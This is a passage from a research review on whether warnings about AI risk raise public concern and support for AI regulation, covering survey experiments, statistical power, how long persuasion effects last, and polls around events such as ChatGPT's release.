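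News accounts are inconsistent about which date worried people most. UC Merced's longer article first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

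A significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 don't establish that the two forecasts had different effects. If the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 SD and the 2026 forecast by 0.09 SD, for example, only the first would be significant with groups of this size, and chance could easily explain the difference. The more cautious claim in the abstract, that bringing the date closer didn't generally make people more worried, is therefore more reliable.

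Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the distant date more believable. A forecast that AI will transform work within two years might alarm people if they believed it, but they may look around their office and decide it's wrong. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about people who accept that the change is near. Menon and Zhang didn't test whether participants found the forecasts credible, and people in 2026 might judge a two-year forecast quite differently.

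### From a general demand for action to a signature

Battiston and colleagues tested three speeches about automation in late 2024 and found a clearer effect on policy views. The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, so the campaigners' inference seems to hold for general demands for action.

Battiston and colleagues let people choose as many as they liked from a list of nine policies, including a universal income, stronger regulation of AI and social media, training, and taxes on firms that use robots. All three speeches about AI, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. Greater concern can't explain these increases, because the optimistic speech produced them too. A simpler explanation is that reading any speech about AI made the subject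 more prominent in people's minds, so they chose more policies than a control group that had read nothing.

The exception was the tax on robots, which attracted more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues write in their discussion that exposure to the speeches did not increase demand for redistribution or the regulation of large technology companies. Their results do show small increases, but they don't show that warning people about job losses increased support for these policies more than reassuring them did.

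Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of all participants did. The polling company wouldn't allow the link until the end of the survey, so people who wanted to sign had to wait and then follow it to another website. Some of them probably lost interest or didn't want to give their names.

Of those who signed, 52% chose the petition that combined promoting AI with protecting workers, 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the speeches people had read, so we don't know whether the pessimistic speech led anyone to sign. For petitions, the paper reports effects on what people said they would do, and about 13 in 14 of those who said they would sign didn't.

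Battiston and colleagues estimate that the petitions would gain 6.8 million signatures in the United States if everyone behaved like their sample. That seems far too optimistic, because most Americans will never take a paid survey that asks them to read about AI and then shows them a petition.

### Parents who would ban what they buy

In the experiments on jobs, concern rose more clearly than support for particular measures. By contrast, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* that information about a risk increased support for a restriction, even though it didn't change what people were willing to buy.

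Their first experiment involved 993 American parents of teenagers. The control group read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. The treatment group also read about a study in which students who had used a chatbot to learn did nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning when tested without it.

The extra information made parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills 0.43 standard deviations more negative. The researchers measured these beliefs by asking parents to estimate the result of a different study, on critical thinking, so that parents couldn't just repeat the number they had read. Parents received a bonus if their estimate was close, which gave them a reason to report their real opinion.

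The researchers then measured how much parents would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading chatbot, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent named a maximum price, and the researchers drew a random sum. Parents whose price was higher than that sum received the subscription, and the others received the money. Under these rules, parents do best by naming what the subscription is worth to them. The information had practically no effect on the price they named (p = 0.747).

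Parents named a price for each of several scenarios, in which the share of teenagers in their state who used AI ranged from 20% to 80%. The average price was more than 60% higher when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

Yet 57% of parents in the treatment group said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% in the control group. The 95% interval for this difference is about 7 to 19 percentage points. The effect is roughly 0.26 SD, so if the information worked only by changing beliefs about thinking skills, the pass-through was 0.26 / 0.43, or about 0.6.

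### Why the same warning can change one answer and not the other

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a child who doesn't use AI loses 4 points of wellbeing by falling behind classmates who do, while a child who uses it loses 2 points through lost skills. If the classmates use AI, a parent will choose it too, because losing 2 points is better than losing 4. But if nobody used it, no child would fall behind or lose skills, so a ban would leave the child 2 points better off.

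Now suppose a warning persuades the parent that they would lose 3 points by using AI. The parent will still choose AI, because 3 is less than 4, but a ban is now more attractive, worth 3 points instead of 2.

This explains why parents might keep allowing AI, but it doesn't fully explain the prices. In the example, the advantage of using AI falls from 2 points to 1, so the parent should offer less money for it. Perhaps parents gave little weight to long-term skills when buying something for the next three months. They may also have thought one more subscription would do little extra harm, since about 93% of their teenagers had already used AI tools.

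Parents spent real money on the subscription, but it cost them nothing to say that no student should be allowed to use AI. A parent who had just read about a risk could give that answer and still buy the subscription. The question was also about a world in which students learned as they had before AI, which may be easier to support than a ban at a particular school where teachers search for phones.

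Parents' demand did not change when they were given one sentence about one study. A later experiment added a summary of a policy report, which warned that the risks of AI in education may outweigh its benefits. This stronger warning reduced the price parents would pay, though they still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI.

The most useful result for campaigns about AI risk is that people's private behaviour is a poor guide to whether they support rules. A worker may use a chatbot every day because her colleagues do, and still want the government to slow the technology down for everyone.

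### Is there any room left for support to rise?

One explanation for small effects on policy views is that most people already support regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters polled on 10 and 11 June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023, 63% of Americans already supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

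How much such high support limits a message's effect depends on the starting level. The table assumes that people's underlying support for a policy follows a bell curve, and that they say yes if their support is above a certain point. It shows how the share who say yes changes when a message raises everyone's underlying support by 0.2 SD.

| Support before the message | Support afterwards | Increase (percentage points) |
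|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 8 |
| 63% | 70% | 7 |
| 86% | 90% | 4 |

A ceiling effect could halve the measured effect on support for an off switch, but would hardly matter for a ban that 63% support. So it can't explain every case where a warning doesn't change policy views. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 64% of the control group wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech still raised that share.

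Proposals that specify who writes the rules and what they are for leave even more room for support to rise. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* rated such proposals from 1 to 7, and the averages ranged only from about 4.5 for the least popular combination to 4.8 for the most popular. Researchers testing whether a warning changes policy views should therefore ask about measures that divide people, such as a licensing law that raises prices, rather than whether AI should have an off switch.

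### Do people distrust the government that would make the rules?

Someone may become more afraid of AI and still oppose regulation because they expect officials to regulate it badly, though the evidence for this explanation is weak.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* concludes that people with more trust in government are more supportive of regulation, but this result appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments on AI were less supportive of slowing it down (a correlation of −0.28) and of banning advanced systems (−0.20). This seems to be because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and both kinds of trust are associated with less support for restrictions. Among people with equal trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted governments more were slightly more supportive of restrictions,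 by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust.

The effect was larger, at 0.12 to 0.16 SD, with a broader measure of trust. That measure included questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly measures whether people think regulation is possible. In the 2025 seven-country survey, trust in government was not significantly related to support for regulating AI.

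Neither survey tested the explanation directly. If distrust stops concern from turning into policy support, a warning should raise support for regulation more among people who trust the government than among those who don't. To test this, researchers would need to measure trust, then randomly assign the warning and compare its effects in the two groups. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives who disliked bureaucracy were more open to particular measures than to "more regulation", which suggests that distrust may depend on how specific the proposal is.

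### Does the policy seem to solve the problem?

People may also fail to see how a policy would prevent the harm they have just read about. In the parents' experiment, the connection was obvious, because students who aren't allowed to use AI can't lose skills by depending on it. A universal basic income is much less directly connected to job losses from AI. It would make unemployment less painful but wouldn't save anyone's job, and many people oppose it for reasons unrelated to AI.

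An experiment by Anelli and co-authors, which Battiston and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. Workers watched videos of AI models doing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, which might slow the technology down, but not for traditional redistribution. The robot tax in Battiston and colleagues' own experiment also fits, because it directly targets the machines that threaten jobs.

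Other results fit this explanation less well. Retraining is an obvious response to automation, yet Menon and Zhang found no effect on support for it. For redistribution, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Telling American workers how likely job loss was in their own occupation changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. The experiment, which predates ChatGPT, may have had this effect because workers learned about their own occupation instead of the economy in general.

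Roniger's hope article appeared to raise support for a regulator at least as much as fear did, which suggests that beliefs about a remedy may matter as much as beliefs about the harm. Support for a policy can also grow without any increase in personal fear, as support for government training did among people who had used ChatGPT.

An experiment could test directly whether people fail to connect job losses to a tax on automation. One group would read a warning about job losses, a second would read a short explanation of how the tax would slow them, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. If people are missing the connection, the warning should raise support for the tax more when the explanation accompanies it.

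### Opposite reactions that cancel out

The average effect on policy support can also be zero because people change their views in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information was more reassuring than most people expected, and it reduced their concerns. Its effect on the policies they wanted went in opposite directions for different groups, depending on what they had previously believed about the future of work.

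Similarly, a warning of job losses might lead one worker to want a basic income and another to want lower taxes so that firms keep hiring.

Researchers can look for this by comparing people with different prior beliefs, as Arntz and colleagues did. Researchers should preregister the groups they plan to compare.

### How many people an experiment needs

The most ordinary explanation is that many experiments are too small to detect the policy effects we should expect. If a warning raises concern by 0.2 SD and the pass-through is 0.3, the effect on policy support is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d (in SD) at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly

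people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With d = 0.06, this gives 15.7 / 0.0036, or about 4,360 people per group. Detecting the increase in concern takes only about 390 per group. An experiment can therefore be large enough to detect that a warning worries people but much too small to show whether it changes their policy views.

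The required size depends heavily on the pass-through. The table assumes that the warning raises concern by 0.2 SD in every case.

| Pass-through | Effect on policy support | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 SD | about 39,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 SD | about 4,360 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 SD | about 1,090 |

If Menon and Zhang divided their participants equally, each group had about 610 people. Even after they combined the three groups that had read a timeline, their chance of detecting a policy effect of 0.06 SD was only about one in four. Their result is consistent with the forecasts having raised policy support slightly or not at all.

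The experiment can still rule out larger effects. If the estimated effect of the combined forecasts on support for a policy was close to zero, the 95% interval would run from about -0.09 to 0.09 SD. If the forecasts raised concern by 0.2 SD, a pass-through of 0.6 would raise policy support by 0.12 SD, which the interval would exclude. A pass-through of 0.3 would raise it by 0.06 SD, which the interval would not exclude. UC Merced's longer article quotes Menon and Zhang as saying that people don't "demand new policies" even when told that human-level AI is a few years away. That is fair as a claim about large changes in opinion, but the data can't rule out small ones.

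Newer trials are also too small to reliably detect small effects. Bottan and Preuss registered a trial in June 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500 and an index of support for AI regulation as one of its main outcomes. The trial has three videos, so about 500 people should see each one. A comparison between two videos would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD.

Researchers can reduce the required sample by also asking for policy views before people read the message. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about half as many people are enough, or around 2,200 per group. Researchers can also use a stronger message. The information that parents read changed their beliefs by 0.43 SD, and with a pass-through of 0.3, a study of a message that strong would need about 940 people per group.

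Small samples don't explain every case in which concern rises but policy support doesn't. Battiston and colleagues had 3,304 people in their control group and 2,650 who read a pessimistic speech about job losses, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. The pessimistic speech raised support for regulation no more than a speech about new jobs did, so concern about jobs is unlikely to have a large effect on support for regulation.

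### Wanting rules without expecting a catastrophe

People can support strict rules on AI without fearing a catastrophe. In the survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, respondents on average slightly disagreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", with a mean of 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was 4.90 for government regulation that slows AI development and 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans.

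These averages don't show how many individuals held both views, but recent polls suggest that many did. In an Ipsos poll from October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% of likely voters wanted an off switch. Even if everyone who saw a high risk wanted the switch, about half of the public would still want it without seeing a high risk. This is only a rough estimate because the polls covered somewhat different populations.

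People have many other reasons to want rules. Respondents to the 2023 survey were much more willing to agree that AI may harm people in the United States (4.94) or future generations (5.07) than that it is likely to cause extinction. They also tended to doubt that the creators of large language models put safety before profits.

Persuading the public that extinction is unlikely may therefore do little to reduce support for regulation. The May 2024 article about AI's benefits made readers more favourable to the technology without significantly reducing the importance they gave to federal regulation. In the British experiment, however, people who used ChatGPT became less likely both to call AI a serious threat to humanity and to want limits on it.

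Support for a policy without much fear of AI may also have little effect on elections. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary written in May 2026, argues that Americans are far from demanding punitive policies on AI because they don't care much about it yet. It notes that AI had not reached the public's top 20 issues, although by January it was rising in importance faster than any other. A voter who wants AI companies to follow safety rules but worries more about rent has little reason to choose a candidate because of those rules. When most people already support a measure, a warning might change politics more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by persuading the few who disagree. An experiment that measures only support for the policy would miss that effect.

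## How long the effects last

In most of the experiments described so far, people answered the last question within minutes of reading or watching the message, but an election or a vote on an AI law may be months away. To learn whether the message still affects attitudes by then, researchers have to question the treatment and control groups again.

### How much of an effect remains

Persistence is the share of the original treatment effect that is left at the follow-up:

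persistence = (treated − control at follow-up) / (treated − control on the day)

Suppose 60% of people who have just read a warning support a licensing law for AI, compared with 54% of a control group. The effect is 6 percentage points. Four weeks later the difference between the groups is 2 points, so one-third of the effect has persisted. If the effect decays exponentially, which means that it loses the same fraction of its remaining size every week, its half-life is

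4 weeks × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 weeks.

Two measurements can't show whether the decay is exponential. The effect might instead drop to 2 points within a few days and then stay there.

| Time since the message | Steady decay (points) | Quick drop to a lasting remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 week | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 weeks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 weeks | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the effect fades steadily, warnings given in spring will have worn off by autumn, and a campaign would do better to spend its money in the last weeks before a vote. If part of the effect lasts, the campaign can start early and keep reaching new people. A third survey, in week 1 or week 12, would help to tell the two patterns apart.

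Measuring what remains of a small effect takes a large sample. When about half the public supports a law, 1,100 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. If the same number answer the follow-up, an estimate of 2 points has a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 6, so the 6-point effect could have disappeared or persisted in full. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect takes about 9,800 people per group, unless adjusting for participants' earlier answers makes the estimate more precise.

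### Why the difference shrinks

An argument's effect may fade because people forget it. They may also remember it but not have it in mind when they answer a survey about AI (a loss of salience), or they may have since heard someone dispute it.

The effect can shrink even if nobody who read the warning returns to their earlier view. Suppose support in the treated group stays at 60%, while support in the control group rises from 54% to 58% because newspapers have printed similar warnings. The effect then falls from 6 points to 2.

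Researchers can partly separate these explanations. Comparing each group's answers with its earlier ones shows whether the treated group's scores fell or the control group's rose. Asking participants what the article said would show whether they had forgotten it. To test for salience, researchers could mention the topic again to a random half of each group, without repeating the argument, and see whether the effect returns. The influence of opposing information is harder to trace, because people who have changed their minds may remember objections better.

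Salience probably matters most for open questions. Georgiadis asked people to list likely causes of human extinction right after they saw material about AI. A month later, some of them might leave AI off the list but, if asked directly, still give it a higher probability than before.

### Follow-ups in research on AI

Few experiments on AI risk seem to have contacted participants again, and reports of how much of an extinction warning's effect remained weeks later are hard to find. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that its April 2023 surveys measured only short-term effects and called for studies that follow people over time. Menon and Zhang similarly cautioned, according to UC Merced, that their survey about AI timelines can't track changes in individuals. Kestin and Soares compared answers from before and after a single event, and Engagious recorded reactions while people listened.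 In Wilson's pilot, 80% said the text had made them more supportive of federal AI regulation, but that support may not have lasted.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* added a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks to check whether one reading session could produce any detectable shift in views. The final measurement came after the reading, so the results can't show whether a shift lasts.

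Three studies on related questions did survey their participants again. In Margalit and Raviv's experiment with online workers, positive comments about AI still had an effect several days later, although more than a third of the 2,375 people invited to the paid tasks did not complete the last survey.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested a reassuring message instead of a warning. In February and March 2019 they told some American and German workers about research in which robots had caused no net loss of jobs. This reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. A follow-up survey showed "no bouncing back" among these workers, which suggests that much of the effect lasted. But they read the message nearly four years before ChatGPT was released, when they were less likely to come across a contrary story about AI soon afterwards.

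*Safety Nudges*, the field study of risk reminders in chatbots, asked people in a follow-up whether their trust in chatbots and their habit of checking answers had changed since before the study. Most of the questions were open-ended. The answers may explain what people learned, but they can't be used to calculate what share of the effect lasted, because that requires a comparison group and the same measure in both the study and the follow-up.

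### Evidence from political persuasion and conversations with AI

The best evidence on how long effects last comes from studies of other subjects. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read opinion pieces on policy. The pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and effects were still present a month later. In *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised when and how heavily a candidate for governor advertised in different areas during a 2006 campaign. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effects soon disappeared.

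An opinion piece gives reasons that a reader can recall later, whereas a short advertisement may mostly bring a candidate to mind. If that explains the difference in how long the effects lasted, the effects of a long article about AI risk should last longer than those of five headlines. But the two studies also differed in other ways. The advertisements ran in a real campaign, and voters choosing a candidate have much more to think about than survey respondents judging one policy.

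Experiments in which people discuss an issue with a chatbot have found a similarly wide range of results. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. Effects on political attitudes seem to fade faster. In Hackenburg's earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to an AI model that argued for a position on a political issue, and between 36% and 42% of the effect on their attitudes remained after one month.

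The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten UK policy issues, then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them. The humans included championship debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the experiments on attitudes (about 69%) answered again, a median of ten months later.

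| Persuader | Effect on the day (points out of 100) | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Most of the change had disappeared by the follow-up, but some of the AI's effect lasted more than half a year. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a demand effect is unlikely to last for months, so the lasting effect makes it more believable that people really changed their minds. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and the estimate of how much of the human persuaders' effect remained is too uncertain to show that people forget human arguments faster than AI ones.

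Together, the 2025 and 2026 studies suggest that the effects fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. If the effects decayed exponentially and about 40% remained after one month, the half-life would be a little over three weeks, and only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months. The 2026 study found that 14% remained, and even the lower end of its interval implies about 3%. But the studies used different AI models and instructions, so perhaps the newer conversations had more durable effects. Exponential decay could explain the 2026 result alone if the half-life were about 3.6 months.

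If warnings about AI fade at similar rates, an initial increase in concern of 0.2 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.08 after one month and 0.03 after ten months. This estimate is speculative because these participants spent around 9 to 14 minutes in a conversation that responded to what they wrote. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. A larger immediate effect doesn't necessarily last longer, but people may remember a more involving experience better.

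Effects on people's actions also faded. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered everyone another £1 and could no longer detect any effect. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore ask for them straight away, since a signature still counts after the signer loses enthusiasm.

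### Would warnings about AI last longer?

AI risk is new to many people, and few have strong opinions to return to once a message's effect fades. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether AI models like ChatGPT work by prediction, by following predefined rules or by replicating the human brain. Only 24% of the control group correctly chose prediction, less than the 33% expected from random guessing. An explanation's effect may last longer if it gives people their first clear idea of how something works.

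But weak opinions are also easy for the next speaker to change. Someone who accepts a warning because they know little about AI may later accept a rebuttal for the same reason. People who know little can still have expectations, and 66% of the same control group already thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. A warning about unemployment might last because it confirms what people already believe, whereas a warning about a rogue AI has fewer existing beliefs to confirm.

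How much a later rebuttal weakens the effect of a warning depends on how convincing it is. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. They rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. If that reaction is typical, promises of dramatic benefits would do little to weaken a warning's effect. A more modest reply, such as that companies can fix the problem before it becomes dangerous, might do more.

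Worry about extinction from AI may also fade sooner in people whose friends and family dismiss the idea. *Just the Facts* (2026), a later experiment on conversations about conspiracy theories, asked people beforehand whether they had already heard arguments against their belief and whether those close to them shared it. It measured belief again immediately after the conversation, so it could not test whether people return to their old belief when they are back among friends who disagree. A follow-up study on AI risk could ask both questions.

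Constant news about AI makes it harder to tell how long an experiment's effects last. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction before seeing any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. (The organisation calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) The two rounds questioned different people, so the comparison is rough, but a control group recruited that December might well have become more aware of AI risk by April without seeing the researchers' material. News can also preserve the effect in the treated group by reminding them of what they read. It could therefore make the effect of a warning seem to fade or seem to last, depending on whether it influences the control group or the treated group more.

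### People who leave and people who repeat themselves

Random assignment can't keep two groups comparable if different kinds of people leave each group before the follow-up.

Dropout rates differed between groups in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), where participants discussed a misconception with an AI tutor, had a neutral conversation with an AI model, or read a textbook passage. Ten days later, 5.6% of the tutor group, 6.4% of the neutral-conversation group and 0.8% of the textbook group had dropped out. After two months, the figures were 11.2%, 20.0% and 8.0%. Those who left had started with misconceptions roughly as strong as those of the people who stayed, which is reassuring. But that comparison can't show whether people whom the tutor had failed to convince were less willing to come back.

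Even a modest difference in who drops out of each group can make an effect seem to last when it hasn't. Suppose a warning about AI has worn off completely, so 60% of each group supports a law. In the control group, the people who drop out are typical, so support among the rest is still 60%. In the treated group of 1,000, the warning annoyed some opponents of the law, and 140 opponents and 60 supporters ignore the second survey. Of the 800 who answer, 540 support the law, or 67.5%. The researchers would wrongly report a lasting effect of 7.5 points.

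Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the effect on the day from the same conversations they later asked about, so a change in who answered could not be mistaken for the effect fading. Participants returned at similar rates after conversations with AI and with humans, and AI still had an advantage after the researchers allowed for the distortion that uneven dropout could have caused.

Asking people the same questions again can make an effect seem to last longer than it did. Someone who answers 8 out of 10 straight after a warning may remember that number a week later and repeat it to seem consistent, even if they are no longer worried. Repeated questions can also make an effect seem to fade sooner than it did, because a first survey about extinction may prompt people in the control group to read about it.

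Reminding people of their earlier answers would make this worse. The *Safety Nudges* follow-up told participants whether their trust rating had risen, fallen or stayed the same during the study, then asked what they had been thinking. This is a sensible way to learn what participants meant by their ratings, but it would spoil a test of whether those ratings had lasted.

A better test would skip the immediate questions for a randomly chosen half of each group. If the warning's effect a month later is just as large in that half, the effect can't have lasted because people wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers.

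## What real events do to opinion

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a warning about AI. News of a real event, such as AI agents breaking into a company's computers, can reach a whole country within days, with no control group set aside beforehand. If a survey happened to be under way when the news broke, researchers can sometimes use the people who had already answered as a substitute control group.

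### Interviews just before and just after an event

Suppose a pollster spends ten days asking 2,000 adults whether they worry about AI. On the sixth morning, newspapers report that an AI system has shut down a hospital. The 1,000 people who have already answered can serve as the control group, and the 1,000 who answer later as the treatment group. This is a natural experiment because the timing of the event determines who answers after hearing the news. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 published studies that had used this method to study terrorist attacks, political scandals and other shocks.

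If 48% worried before the report and 53% after it, the rise is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The margin of error is therefore about 4.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4. Crediting the rise to the news from the hospital also takes two assumptions:

1. The time at which people answered had nothing to do with their opinions.
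2. Nothing else that could affect the answers changed at the same time.

The first assumption often fails because some people are easier to reach. In the European Social Survey, Muñoz and colleagues found that older people, less educated people and those without jobs tended to be interviewed earlier. The table shows how that could affect the survey about AI if younger people worry more.

| | Before the news | After the news |
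|---|---|---|
| People under 50, as a share of respondents | 40% | 65% |
| People under 50 who worry | 60% | 60% |
| People aged 50 or over who worry | 40% | 40% |
| All respondents who worry | 48% | 53% |

Nobody's opinion has changed, but the total has risen by the same 5 points. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups' age, education, region and so on, and can then reweight the answers to give both groups the same mix. Region matters when interviewers finish one area before moving to the next. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, examines this problem in detail. Reweighting can't correct for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a dislike of answering questions about technology.

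The second assumption fails if another big story breaks in the same week, or if worry was already rising. Researchers can search news archives for competing stories and run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with an earlier date to check whether opinion appears to change then too. The government's response is harder to separate from the event. If the president goes on television that evening to say that AI is safe, the survey measures the combined effect of the shutdown and the speech.

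The method finds effects too often even when nothing happened. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* describes more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, in which the usual calculations produced false positives at more than double the expected rate of 5%. If the rate were exactly 10%, the margin of error would have to grow by about a fifth to bring it back to 5%. In the hospital example, the margin would grow from 4.4 points to 5.2, and the 5-point rise would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

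### Comparing polls that are months apart

No published study appears to have used this method to study ChatGPT's release, the public warnings of 2023 or the AI incidents of 2026. The evidence on those events comes mostly from separate polls taken weeks or months apart. If the same pollster asks the same question in the same way, a difference between two polls is probably a real change in opinion, but anything that happened between them could have caused it.

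When the pollster or the wording also changes, comparing polls can get even the direction of a change in opinion wrong. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, after the open letter calling for a pause, Rethink Priorities (2023) put the figure at 70% with a very similar question. Taken at face value, the two polls would suggest that support for regulation rose by 15 points, but also that Americans became far more optimistic about AI. The share who expected it to do more good than harm was 9% in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Much of the gap in optimism, at least, is probably due to the questions, since Rethink Priorities offered more answer options and Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves".

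Two polls from 2026 also should not be treated as one series. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, 64% said so. Because the polls come from different pollsters, the lower figure does not show that Americans became calmer after a summer in which AI agents hacked a company.

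### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share that Fortune (2023) described as "pretty much in line" with the year before. By August 2023, Pew's figure had risen to 52%.

Concern didn't jump immediately after ChatGPT's release but rose over the next eight months and then stayed up, a much more lasting change than any experiment on AI risk has found. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, since it gave many people their first experience of such a system and gave newspapers a reason to write about AI every day. But the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction also came out in those months, and Pew's figures don't show how much each contributed.

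In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) found a similar change in Switzerland over a longer period. They surveyed about 1,500 people in January and February 2022 and a similar number of different people in July and August 2023, asking how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Both surveys gave the same definition of AI, with digital assistants and self-driving cars among the examples, which makes it less likely that the second group was just picturing a chatbot.

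One weakness of the study is the 17-month gap between its surveys. The first came ten months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the change may have happened before then. The study also had no comparison country without ChatGPT, though it is hard to think of a suitable one.

A weekly survey of Americans could have dated the change more precisely, but it ended in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, preprint updated June 2026) reports that average support for developing AI stayed on the favourable side of the scale in all 82 weeks of the survey, which began in 2020.

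### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Pollsters had little reason to ask about a six-month pause before the March 2023 letter proposed one, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the polls that showed majority support for it.

Rethink Priorities' polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the statement of 30 May 2023, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives warned of extinction from AI. In April, 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and in June 68% did. With about 2,400 people in each poll, the margin of error on that fall is at least 2.6 points, so worry probably did rise slightly. But other news about AI in those two months could also explain the rise. Even if the statement caused all of it, about two-thirds of the public still worried little or not at all.

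A Dutch panel study found no sign of alarm over the same months. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, questioned the same people four times about ChatGPT between January and October 2023, and analysed 2,056 news articles that mentioned it. People who had heard of ChatGPT came to expect its effects on society to be slightly better and slightly smaller. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell.

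News coverage helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, Dubèl and colleagues' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to articles about it would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But reading more negative coverage had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. The researchers estimated exposure from how often people said they read each newspaper or website, a crude measure that could hide a small effect.

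The Dutch results don't necessarily contradict the American and Swiss ones. Someone can like ChatGPT and still object to AI in important decisions. The Dutch researchers also asked for opinions only from people who had heard of ChatGPT, and by October that group included many who hadn't heard of it in January.

### American opinion before the incidents of 2026

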